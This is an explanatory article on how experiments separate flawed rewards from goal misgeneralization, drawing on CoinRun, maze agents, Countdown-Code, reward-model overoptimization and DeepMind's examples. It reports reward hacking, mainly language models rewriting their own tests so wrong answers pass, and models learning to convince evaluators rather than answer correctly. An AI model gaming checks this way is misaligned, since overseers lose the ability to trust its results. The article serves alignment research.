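# How experiments measure the gap between what a model was trained on and what it learned

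## What was intended, what was rewarded and what was learned

Developers choose a signal that scores what a modern AI model does, and a training algorithm adjusts the model until the scores are high, so no one writes the model's behaviour line by line. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, receives a number (the reward) and changes in whatever way increases it. The model's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a thermostat as an example. The situation is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. After enough trial and error, the policy becomes something like "heater on below 70".

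When a trained model misbehaves, it helps to distinguish three things. The *intended goal* is what the designers wanted the model to do. The *training reward* is the signal that training maximized. The *learned goal* is the objective that best describes what the trained model pursues. There is a *specification gap* when the training reward favors something the designers did not want, and a *learning gap* when the learned goal differs from the training reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example of a specification gap, an experiment in which human feedback rewarded convincing answers although the designers wanted correct ones. The AI systems became better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but they did not answer correctly more often.

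### Ten levels with the coin at the right

The gap between what a model was trained on and what it learned is easiest to see in a toy case, such as a platform game with ten training levels. The character starts in the middle, the obstacles differ from level to level, and a coin always lies at the far right. Touching the coin earns a reward of 1, and nothing else is rewarded. The designers want a character that gets coins, so the reward exactly matches what they want.

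The rules "get the coin" and "go right" each earn 10 out of 10 on these levels. The training algorithm's only evidence about a policy is the reward that policy earns, so it has no evidence favoring either rule. Which one emerges depends on the inductive biases of the network and the algorithm, meaning the kinds of solution they reach most easily, and "go right" may well be the easier one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) tested a version of this in a real game. When the coin was moved, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

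Suppose the designers add an eleventh level with the coin at the far left, where "get the coin" earns 1 and "go right" earns 0. Testing the model on this level shows which rule it learned. If the designers also train on it, "go right" averages 10/11, or about 0.91, across all the levels, so training weakly favors "get the coin".

Even a clear result on the eleventh level does not show exactly which goal the model learned. If the character runs right, its goal might be to go right, to reach the end wall or to get away from the start, since all three would produce the same run. A test can only distinguish goals that lead to different behaviour in it.

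### A grader that accepts wrong answers

The opposite kind of failure doesn't require a new level. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built *Countdown-Code* to study it. A language model receives some numbers and a target, and has to combine the numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals the target. It can edit two files, one for the solution and one for the test that checks it. Apart from a small reward for correct formatting, the model receives a reward of 1 if the test reports success. It can earn this reward by solving the puzzle or by rewriting the test so that it always reports success. The researchers separately check each expression against the original puzzle, but don't use the result in training. They count a run as a hack if the test passes but the expression is wrong.

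The model that rewrites its test and the character that runs right both competently do something nobody wanted, but the rewritten test earns a training reward of 1, while running right when the coin is on the left earns 0. In his essay *Outer vs inner misalignment*, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo uses this difference to classify such failures. Competent but undesirable behaviour points to a misspecified reward if it earns a high reward, and to a misgeneralized goal if it earns a low one.

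The criterion works as long as everyone agrees on how to apply the old reward in the new situation. Ngo points out that it fails when the two situations differ greatly. If the new game has banknotes and no coins, there may be several reasonable ways to extend the original reward, and the same behaviour can count as either kind of failure depending on which one we choose.

A flawed reward does not determine what a model will learn from it. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly on the exploitable reward, and only two learned to exploit it; the other six got better at the actual puzzles. The researchers then repeated the experiment with models that had not cheated, first training them to imitate about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model, roughly 1.2% of which cheated. After the same reinforcement learning, one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated about 96% of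 the time. The loophole had not changed, so the difference came from what the model had learned beforehand. The cheating rate is therefore a poor measure of how bad a reward is, and a low rate does not prove that the reward is sound.

### Two things that go by the name "proxy"

Researchers use "proxy" for the trouble in both of these examples, and they mean different things by it.

"Proxy" sometimes means a flawed reward that training optimizes because the true reward is unavailable or too expensive. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, for example, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) reward a coding model for the share of an incomplete set of tests that its program passes, and hold back the complete set as a better measure. The score on the incomplete set is the *proxy reward*, the score on the complete set is the *gold reward*, and the proxy reward minus the gold reward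 for the same program is the *proxy–gold gap*.

In the other use, a proxy is a goal that a model may learn even when its reward is correct. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a goal that calls for similar behaviour to the true goal in most training situations and radically different behaviour in some new ones. "Go right" is a *proxy goal* in this sense, since nobody wrote it into the reward.

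The two problems also need different repairs. To fix a proxy reward, designers have to change what training rewards; ten thousand more puzzles will not help while the model can still rewrite the test. If the model has learned a proxy goal, the reward can stay as it is, but training needs to include situations in which pursuing the wrong goal earns less reward. This works only if the reward is right in those unusual situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is, but concede that in practice rewards may be wrong in such corner cases. A team trying to close a learning gap can therefore encounter a specification gap.

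### The experimenters' tools

Reinforcement learning needs an algorithm to turn rewards into changes of policy, and these experiments usually use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO samples actions from the current policy, makes the well-rewarded ones more likely, and limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version. Some of the newer coding experiments, including those of Beigi and Khalifa and their colleagues, use a related algorithm, GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

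For many tasks, such as writing a helpful reply, no program can compute the reward. Developers instead train a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between two texts to give any text a single score. They use this score as the training reward. It is almost by definition a proxy reward, because it only approximates the human judgements behind it.

A reward model can also improve outputs with no further training of the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger n gives the search more chances to find an answer that the reward model overrates.

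To say how far a policy has moved from where it started, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a given prompt, with π the new policy and π₀ the initial one, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

summed over all possible answers y. If the two policies give every answer the same probability, the result is zero. Suppose a model at first answers "yes" and "no" equally often, and after training answers "yes" 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 · log(1.8) + 0.1 · log(0.2), about 0.37 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Swapping the two policies gives about 0.51, so this is a distance only in a loose sense. Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward during training, which holds the policy near its starting point.

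For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.4 nats for the best of 10 answers, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000. They also found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Because a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, they advise against using KL to compare how strongly two different methods have optimized.

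Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those in testing, such as the coin's move to the left. It affects reward models as well as policies. A reward model is trained on a certain range of texts, and a policy optimized against it may start to produce texts outside that range, where the reward model's scores are less reliable.

A probe is a simple model, usually a linear one, that researchers train to predict some property of an input from the network's internal activations, the numbers that its layers compute. They train it on many inputs for which they already know the property. If the probe also predicts well on new inputs, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it. For example, a probe might accurately predict the coin's position from the activations of an agent that always runs to the right.

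### Older names for the gaps

The distinction predates most of the experiments. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a "reward-result gap", the difference between the reward model and the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the agent's policy. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer, from an agent's behaviour, a reward that would explain it. The paper's list of causes includes sparse rewards, training that stalls and too little exploration. The gap therefore covers agents that are only partly trained or perform poorly, as well as agents that competently pursue the wrong goal.

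A year later, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment", which are still in use. Outer alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the training objective and what the programmers intend. Inner alignment, as the paper defines it, concerns a "mesa-optimizer", a network that itself searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The problem is to make that internal objective match the training objective.

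An inner alignment problem in the 2019 sense is narrower than a learning gap. A game character that runs right by reflex has learned something other than what was rewarded, but if it contains no search and no internal objective, it has no inner alignment problem in this sense. Langosco and colleagues say that their game experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization. Later writers have often used "inner alignment" more loosely. In the simplest version of the distinction in Ngo's essay, "inner alignment failure" and "goal misgeneralization" mean the same thing.

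### Stand-ins for what nobody can observe

Of the three things to compare, only the training reward can be inspected, and only by those who ran the training. The intended goal is in people's heads. Leike and colleagues note that real-world tasks do not come with a reward function, and that the objective of such a task is available only indirectly, through the user's intentions. To measure a specification gap, an experimenter must therefore choose something measurable to stand in for the intended goal.

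The experiments differ in what they use to represent the intended objective. Khalifa and colleagues use exact arithmetic, which leaves little room for dispute but restricts them to a very simple task. Beigi and colleagues use the complete test suite, which is only as good as its tests. Gao and colleagues use a large reward model in place of human judges, because enough human labels would have cost too much. Their measurements show how far optimization departs from that model's scores, and applying the results to human opinion requires a further argument. Langosco and colleagues call the training reward the "intended objective", which is reasonable in a game about coins but sets the specification gap to zero by definition.

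The learned goal is even harder to identify. Behaviour alone never determines it, because any behaviour fits some objective. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a bottle cap perfectly "optimizes" the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Experimenters who infer a goal from behaviour must choose in advance which goals to consider, and their results depend on that choice.

Others define the goal as something inside the model. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) say a policy has an internally represented goal when it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured outcomes. They wrote that it was an open question how far networks without a built-in planner do this. Probes can help investigate what a model represents internally, but they need labels, and the labels are another proxy. Beigi and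 colleagues took their labels from the coding model's own written assessments of fixed programs, which two other language models then scored from 0 to 5. Their probes therefore most directly detect what the model would write about a program if asked. To connect that with what the model does, they had to intervene. When they removed the directions they had found from its activations, the model cheated less.

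## CoinRun and the mazes: moving the goal at test time

To look for learned goals in behaviour, Langosco and colleagues trained agents in simple video games where the rewarded object always had the same position, or the same colour and shape. They then changed whichever had been constant and watched where the agents went.

The researchers adapted the games from Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games in which a program generates each level at random. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen and usually trained with PPO on 100,000 different levels. They needed this variety because an agent that has memorized a few sequences of moves will fail in any new level, whatever its goal. The researchers wanted the agents to still play skillfully after the goal was moved, so that where they went would be evidence of what they had learned to pursue.

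### Four games, four proxy goals

In CoinRun, the coin is next to a wall at the right end of the level. It is worth 10 points, and touching it ends the level. For the test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place that the character could reach. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin. They describe its proxy goal as "move right".

In the game Maze I, a mouse looks for a piece of cheese. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and when the researchers moved it at test time, the mouse went to the corner anyway. They then trained more agents with the cheese at a random spot in a region around the corner, and varied the size of the region. Even during training, a mouse that heads for the corner in these mazes can find nothing there. The agents still used location as a proxy for the cheese unless the region was quite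 large, which somewhat surprised the researchers.

In Maze II, the mouse trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so it could not learn to go to a fixed location. At test time the maze contained a red line and a yellow gem, so the mouse could match either the shape or the colour of its old target. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding trials in which it had to cross the line to get there. Langosco and colleagues say that it learned to go to the yellow object.

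This counts as a mistake only if the designers wanted the mouse to seek lines, which the training reward did not specify. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) also found that shrinking the image for the network hid lines about 50% of the time and gems only about 20%. Some of the 89% may therefore reflect which object was visible. But the preference for colour also appeared in an earlier version of the experiment with different objects, described in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021). In that version, a mouse trained on a yellow gem later almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem.

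In Keys and Chests, the mouse collects keys and uses one to open each chest. It gets a reward only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The mouse still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the level trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen. The researchers describe its goal as "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests". The description has to include chests because a mouse that only collected keys would have received no reward in training.

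### Separating a wrong goal from poor play

An agent can also miss the coin because an enemy kills it. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues give an example in which a change of contrast corrupts the agent's view of the game. The agent's skills no longer work, so its failure is weak evidence about its goal.

The CoinRun experiment counts two kinds of failure separately. If the agent dies or gets stuck, and so reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level, that is a capability failure. If it misses the coin but reaches the end, that is goal misgeneralization. The experiment measures capability failures on the training levels and misgeneralization on levels with randomly placed coins, so the two rates are not shares of one total. An agent that dies halfway through a test level has not misgeneralized by this count, but it has not collected the coin either, so a lower rate of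 misgeneralization does not necessarily mean more coins.

Success is ambiguous too, because the coin often lies on the agent's path and the agent may pick it up by accident. To estimate how often this happens, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. This gives the misgeneralization rate of an agent that ignores coins completely. The agent trained only with coins at the right end had a somewhat lower rate, so the visible coin may have had a small influence on it.

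Accidental successes are very common. In a replication using *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that picked at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected the coin 55.50% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. This baseline differs from the invisible coin because the program plays much worse than a trained agent. The recordings suggest that the agent pursued the coin less often than its success rate alone might imply. In one of them, it jumps up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

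Armstrong and colleagues work with a company, Aligned AI, and their paper promotes the company's proprietary algorithm. The algorithm used unlabelled images from 50 test levels to produce two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right side. A person chose the coin reward, and after further training on it, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. The original training data evidently supported both rewards, and one human choice was enough to decide between them.

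### A few coins in other places

Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Placing it randomly in just 2% of the levels made the agents generalize much better, and higher shares helped more. A reader of the 2021 post, adamShimi, noted that in its graph the 2% had cut the rate of misgeneralization to about a third.

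Randomly placing 2% of the coins in training changed what most agents did at test time, even though the incentive to change was weak. Suppose an agent that always runs right finishes every level and picks up a randomly placed coin 59% of the time, as in the replication. With 2% of coins placed randomly, it still earns 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.59, or about 99.2% of the available reward, leaving only about 0.8% to gain.

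The extra coins don't have to be spread over the whole level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues that introduced the term, repeats the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level. The resulting agent collected coins anywhere in the level. The maze agents needed a much broader spread of cheese positions, so there is no general figure for how much variety is enough. Later experiments tested this in finer steps.

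adamShimi pointed out, however, that capability failures became more frequent as the share of randomly placed coins rose, and guessed that some agents had learned that running right was not enough but had not become good at anything more complicated. Dead agents do not count as misgeneralizing, so some of the improvement could come from agents that died before reaching the end. Such deaths are unlikely to be the main cause of an effect as large as the one at 2%, but the exact size of the improvement depends on how many there were.

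### Two goals in one network

The CoinRun agent has two outputs. The *actor* chooses the next action, and the *critic* estimates from the current screen how much reward is still to come. During training, PPO uses these estimates to calculate whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, and adjusts the actor accordingly. After training, the actor chooses actions without using the critic's estimates. The two share a network that processes the image, but each has its own layers on top, so the actor's choices may not match the critic's estimates.

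Jacob Hilton and colleagues had earlier analysed another CoinRun agent and found that the coin seemed to contribute to its critic's estimate. When jbkjr and Langosco put that agent into levels with a moved coin, it ran past the coin, as their own agent had. They applied Hilton's tools to these levels and generally found no positive contribution from the coin. Hilton commented on their post that his agent had trained on an older version of the game that looked slightly different, so their test had changed the game's appearance as well as the coin's position.

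Langosco and colleagues then tested the critic more directly by comparing its estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

One CoinRun experiment compared the critic with the actor in levels where the character could pass through the wall at the end. The critic's estimate was highest when the character stood just in front of the wall, where the coin had always been in training. If the actor had been seeking the position the critic rated highest, it would have stopped there or turned back after passing through. The actor reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

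The actor's behaviour fits "move right" and the critic's estimates fit "be at the wall", but the reward was for getting the coin. In training, all three coincided because the wall was solid and the coin stood beside it. In this sense the trained system had two different learned goals, so repairing the critic would not necessarily repair the actor. For the same reason, a goal inferred from the critic may not predict what the character does.

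However, "goal" is a loose word for what the critic has, because the critic only predicts reward, and its outputs don't move the character after training. Its high estimate at the wall was accurate on every training level. Its lower estimates beyond the wall are for a place that did not exist in training, so they may reflect unfamiliar scenery more than any preference. The result about the actor is easier to interpret because the actor's outputs control what the character does.

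### The agents-and-devices definition

Calling an agent "competent but misdirected" is a judgement by eye. Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition. It builds on a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) for deciding whether a system is worth describing in terms of goals. The method compares two explanations of a trajectory, the record of what a system observed and did. One explanation treats the system as a *device*, which follows a rule that maps its observations to actions. The other treats it as an *agent*, which chooses actions that score well under some reward function.

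The calculation starts with a list of candidate reward functions R and a list of candidate devices d. The observer gives each candidate a prior probability, written η. The next step is to work out how probable the observed trajectory τ would be under each candidate. For a reward function, this means finding the best action in every situation. The agent need not be perfect: the calculation assumes that it takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and then averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. Devices get a similar allowance for error. The last step is to add up the results, weighted by the priors:

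p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η_agt(R), summed over all candidate reward functions,

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η_dev(d), summed over all candidate devices.

These two sums are the "mixtures" in the definition. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns a low reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories there. If the observer initially considers agents and devices equally likely, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the policy is an agent is p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev). Bayes' rule also ranks the possible goals, since the probability of each goal R given the trajectory is proportional to p(τ | R) · η_agt(R).

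Langosco and colleagues tried this out on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The candidate goals were to reach any one of the accessible squares, or to reach the target wherever it happened to be. The candidate devices could see only what kind of square they were facing. The researchers scripted four types of trajectory, each from a random starting point, and obtained these results:

| Scripted behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
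|---|---|---|---|
| Target in its usual place; shortest path to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Target moved; shortest path to its old place (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Target in its usual place; random moves unless the path crosses a memorized route (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Target moved; shortest path to its new place (robust success) | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

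Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a better explanation. For the misgeneralizing trajectories, the difference is 15.9, so if the logarithms are natural, these trajectories are about eight million times more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. Random wandering is improbable under both, but slightly more probable under the device mixture. Comparing the mixtures only separates the capability failure from the other three rows, so the reward is needed to tell the misgeneralizing policy from the robust one.

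The researchers wrote these trajectories to represent their own categories, rather than taking them from a trained network. The table therefore confirms that the definition sorts clear cases correctly, but real behaviour can be less clear. In another gridworld, Orseau and colleagues found that a system that just turns whenever it meets a wall is almost certainly a device, although one might say it "wants to avoid walls". A system that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent.

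The verdict can also depend on the observer's assumptions. One trajectory heads for one balloon and then switches to another. If the observer allows for changes of goal, the trajectory looks like an agent's, because the agent figure is lower than the device figure (30.3 against 64.5, on the scale used in the table). If the observer assumes a fixed goal, the agent figure rises to 92.1 and the trajectory looks like a device's.

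This matters for CoinRun, because it might be just as easy to call "run right and jump when something is in the way" a reflex as a goal. Orseau and colleagues regard a thermostat as a borderline case for this reason. Langosco and colleagues computed the mixtures only for the gridworld, so it is an open question whether their best-known agent meets their formal definition.

Applying the gridworld method to CoinRun would take a huge amount of computation. The grid has at most a few hundred goals, and a computer can find the best route to each of them exactly, but nobody can calculate the best action for every possible CoinRun screen. Langosco and colleagues mention the alternative of training a new agent on each candidate reward and seeing how it behaves. Each of their training runs took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, so 400 candidates would take 12,000 hours and still leave out most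 of the goals one could define on a video game. Langosco and colleagues add that it is generally hard to choose a sensible prior over goals. Devices are also hard to model, because the gridworld method counts what a system does each time it meets the same observation, and in a game with moving enemies the same screen rarely comes up twice.

A later measure has similar limits. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a system on how much better one can predict its behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal, with some level of competence, than by assuming that it acts at random. A mouse that chooses between left and right, and goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, scores 0.19 out of a possible 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues say that the calculation may be intractable in complex settings, and they leave it to future work to distinguish true goals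 from spurious ones that happen to predict behaviour in one set of situations.

One of their experiments shows how inferring a policy's goal from its behaviour can go wrong. They computed the best policy for reaching any square in a goal region, made the region larger, and searched for the goal that best explained the policy's behaviour. As the region grew, a narrower goal fitted better than the real one, because the policy always went to the nearest squares and never needed the rest. An observer might have concluded that the policy had learned the wrong goal, although it was optimal for the right one.

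### Which goals still fit

In all four games, Langosco and colleagues proposed the proxy goal themselves and then checked that the behaviour matched it. They acknowledge that other goals might also match, and say that a plausible proxy is enough for their purposes. That is reasonable if the claim is that the CoinRun agent does not pursue the coin, but showing what it pursues instead requires more evidence.

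The agent walked through the permeable end wall 114 times out of 114, which it would not have done if its goal were to be at that wall. But its goal might still have been to get away from its starting point, which was always on the left. Starting the agent at the right-hand end would distinguish that goal from moving right.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies a formal test of intention to these agents and finds further evidence that the standard agent is not pursuing the coin. If an agent goes to the end of the level in order to get the coin, it should stop going there when the coin is directly in front of it. The standard agent continues to the end anyway, while an agent trained with coins in varied places changes course and passes the test.

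For Keys and Chests, the candidate goals are harder to separate. adamShimi suggested that the mouse's goal might be to collect all the keys and then open all the chests, which is a poor plan but differs from hoarding keys. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who experimented with a version of the game, found it difficult to define any proxy goal for it. They reported the average number of keys the mouse was carrying, and treated more than three as a sign that it put too much weight on keys, since it could reach at most three chests.

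Sometimes no simple goal fits an agent's behaviour. Peli, writing on the Alignment Forum, analysed one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, a mouse that had trained with the cheese anywhere in the five-by-five region at the upper right. In 5,239 test mazes, the mouse came to a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the corner. Someone predicting whether the mouse got the cheese would be right 71.4% of the time by always guessing the more common outcome. Using three distances to make the prediction raised the accuracy to 82.4%: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and both the walking distance and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The mouse was more likely to get the cheese when these distances were short.

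Neither "get the cheese" nor "go to the corner" predicts this pattern. A mouse that wanted both, and preferred to get them sooner, would care about walking distance but not straight-line distance. Peli suspects that the agent has no fixed goal, only several tendencies that depend on context, but concedes that the statistics are not rigorous and that a more carefully specified goal might still explain the data. In a second batch of mazes, leaving out the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese made no difference to the predictions. The evidence for the other two distances is stronger. When Peli and a colleague edited mazes by hand to lengthen the walk to the cheese without changing any straight-line distance, the mouse became less likely to go to the cheese.

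Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that under most models of behaviour, several reward functions are consistent with the same policy. Some of them differ only in scale. For example, the best actions are the same whether a coin is worth 10 points or 20. Others lead to different actions in situations that have not come up yet, and only these can cause problems later.

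Another possibility is that the CoinRun agent is looking for the coin but fails to recognize it away from the wall. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) analyses the general problem of what an agent might do in a new environment when its past behaviour leaves both its goal and its model of the world undetermined. There is some evidence that recognition was part of the problem in CoinRun. When jbkjr and Langosco examined which image features the network responded to, they found one that picked out coins in ordinary levels, but none that detected coins independently of their surroundings in the altered levels. They called these results inconclusive. An agent would run past a moved coin whether it failed to recognize the coin or was not pursuing it. Shah and colleagues therefore count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the model is capable of pursuing the intended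 goal in the new setting.

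## Five DeepMind examples: requiring that the model could have done the right thing

It is hard to tell by watching a model whether it could have pursued the intended goal, because an ability it never uses looks the same as one it lacks. *Goal Misgeneralization*, by Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, therefore defines ability by how easily people can bring it out.

The definition treats a model as a function that turns inputs into outputs. For a game-playing agent, the input is everything it has observed and done so far, and the output is its next action. For a language model, the input is a prompt and the output is text. The definition therefore doesn't require reinforcement learning, and it doesn't require the network to contain anything like a goal. It rests on two terms:

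- A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch.
- Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* in some setting if it already does the corresponding task well there, without any tuning.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model trained with correct feedback is capable of the intended goal in the test setting, but behaves in a way that is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with a different one. Suppose a chatbot should reply in the user's language, was trained only on English questions, and answers a French question in English. This is goal misgeneralization if adding one line to the prompt gets it to reply in good French, and a capability failure if it would first have to learn French.

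The capability criterion goes back to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its programming model Codex. The researchers wanted to find problems that would persist as models became more capable, so they had to exclude mistakes caused by lack of skill. They gave Codex 158 programming problems, sometimes preceded by three correct solutions to other problems and sometimes by three solutions with subtle bugs. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the difference was greater in larger models. Its better results after correct examples are direct evidence that it could have written better code. The researchers acknowledged that the buggy examples might have hurt performance only because they were unfamiliar, but thought this unlikely because the training data contained many similar bugs.

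### Four examples with correct feedback

Shah and colleagues looked for examples that met three requirements. The model had to behave well in training and badly after the shift. It had to clearly retain some capabilities. And they had to be able to attribute a goal to it, meaning that it scored close to the maximum on some non-trivial task in the new setting. A model can retain some capabilities without being capable of the intended goal, and the examples differ in how well they show that the model was capable of that goal.

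In Monster Gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses a point when a monster catches it. If it is carrying a shield, it loses no points, and the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which shields mattered a great deal, and tested it on 200-step episodes. Shields were useless after the monsters were gone, but the agent still collected many more of them. Another agent, trained on 100-step episodes, switched almost entirely to apples at that point. This is the clearest of the examples because the 25-step agent had also learned to collect apples, so it could evidently recognize and reach them.

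In Tree Gridworld, an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, with no separate test phase. New trees appear faster when more trees are left. At first the agent chops badly, so there are plenty of trees and faster chopping earns more. As it improves, it chops trees faster than they grow back and wipes them out, although chopping more slowly would have earned more in the long run. The agent's improvement causes the distribution shift. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, the authors' post about the paper, explains that all of an agent's past experience can count as training and its next action as the test.

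The trees eventually grow back and the agent recovers. One reader argued in a comment on the post that the agent therefore succeeds at the intended goal, and that a simple learner has to make the mistake once to learn from it. This is a fair objection to the claim that the agent could already chop sustainably when the trees ran out. If it needed the disaster to learn to space out its chopping, it lacked that skill beforehand.

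The third example uses Gopher, a DeepMind language model, without changing the network. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes a prompt with ten worked dialogues about expressions such as x + y − 3. In each one, the model asks for the values of two unknown variables and then gives the answer. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns, so it hadn't merely learned to ask two questions. But when there were no unknowns, it still always asked at least one question before answering, such as "What's 6?" The arithmetic was well within its abilities, and a natural way to test whether it could have answered without asking would be to add a dialogue without unknowns to the prompt.

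The fourth example comes from an earlier paper by DeepMind's Cultural General Intelligence Team, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022). An agent in a simulated 3D world has to visit coloured spheres in an order it isn't told. It gets 1 point for each correct sphere and loses 1 for each wrong one. With five spheres, a random order is right one time in 12. During training, the agent shared the world with an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers substituted an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a bad order, the agent followed that too. It did far worse than a random policy, even though its inputs included its negative rewards.

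This agent may not have been able to do the right thing. To succeed next to an anti-expert, it would have had to ignore the other player and find the order by trial and error. But the Cultural General Intelligence Team found that their agent could not solve the task when no bot was present.

Another of the team's experiments suggests the opposite. In a small, flat world with four spheres, an agent learned first to follow the bot, then to remember its route, and finally to work out the order by experimenting. The team saw agents learn to experiment only after they had learned from a bot. An agent that can follow may therefore be much closer to solving the task alone than an untrained one, which matters because the definition compares tuning with learning from scratch. To settle this, someone would have to train the follower beside anti-experts and measure how long it took to stop following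 them. Shah and colleagues don't report such a test for any of their examples.

### The agent that cannot recognize the coin

The CoinRun paper, by Langosco and colleagues, has no capability criterion. Under its agents-and-devices definition, a policy misgeneralizes if it earns little reward while acting in a goal-directed way, whether or not some tuning could have made it do the right thing. The introduction describes an agent that "might not recognize the coin" in a new place and competently goes to the wrong position.

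Under the DeepMind definition, this agent's failure is goal misgeneralization only if the agent passes the tuning test. Suppose its network detects coins only when they are next to a wall. If a little training on levels with moved coins fixes this, the agent was capable of getting the coin, and its failure fits both definitions. If it has to learn to see coins almost from scratch, the failure fits only the CoinRun definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term more loosely than either definition does, for a model that draws incorrect general lessons from its training data.

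The experiments on CoinRun so far don't settle whether the agent could have pursued the coin. The search for a coin detector in the network was inconclusive. Further training on the coin reward made Armstrong and colleagues' agent collect more coins, but this is evidence that the agent was already capable of pursuing them only if the training was short compared with learning to get coins from scratch. The agent's skill at dodging monsters isn't evidence of this capability, since it can dodge monsters without seeing coins. In later work, Abdel Sadek and colleagues check that a policy with a low score is still good at pursuing the proxy goal in the test levels, which rules out general incompetence but does not show that the policy could have pursued the true goal.

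The CoinRun definition is enough for judging whether an agent is dangerous, because an agent that skilfully goes to the wrong place can do harm whether or not it could have recognized the right one. The capability criterion matters more for repairing the agent, because it separates agents that only need evidence about what the designers want from agents that also need a new skill.

### How quick is "quickly"?

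Shah and colleagues call the meaning of quick tuning a thorny question. They compare tuning with learning from scratch, which is easy to do for a small game-playing agent because one can train a fresh copy and count the steps. For a large language model, starting from scratch could mean repeating its pretraining, and almost any later training is quick by comparison. A team might therefore teach a model something new by fine-tuning it on a hundred thousand examples and still conclude that it had been capable all along.

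Recent experiments suggest that a much stricter limit would often work. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of a performance gap. *Bits That Count* reports that if a model already has a capability, a few bits of information in a single example can often unlock a large part of its best performance.

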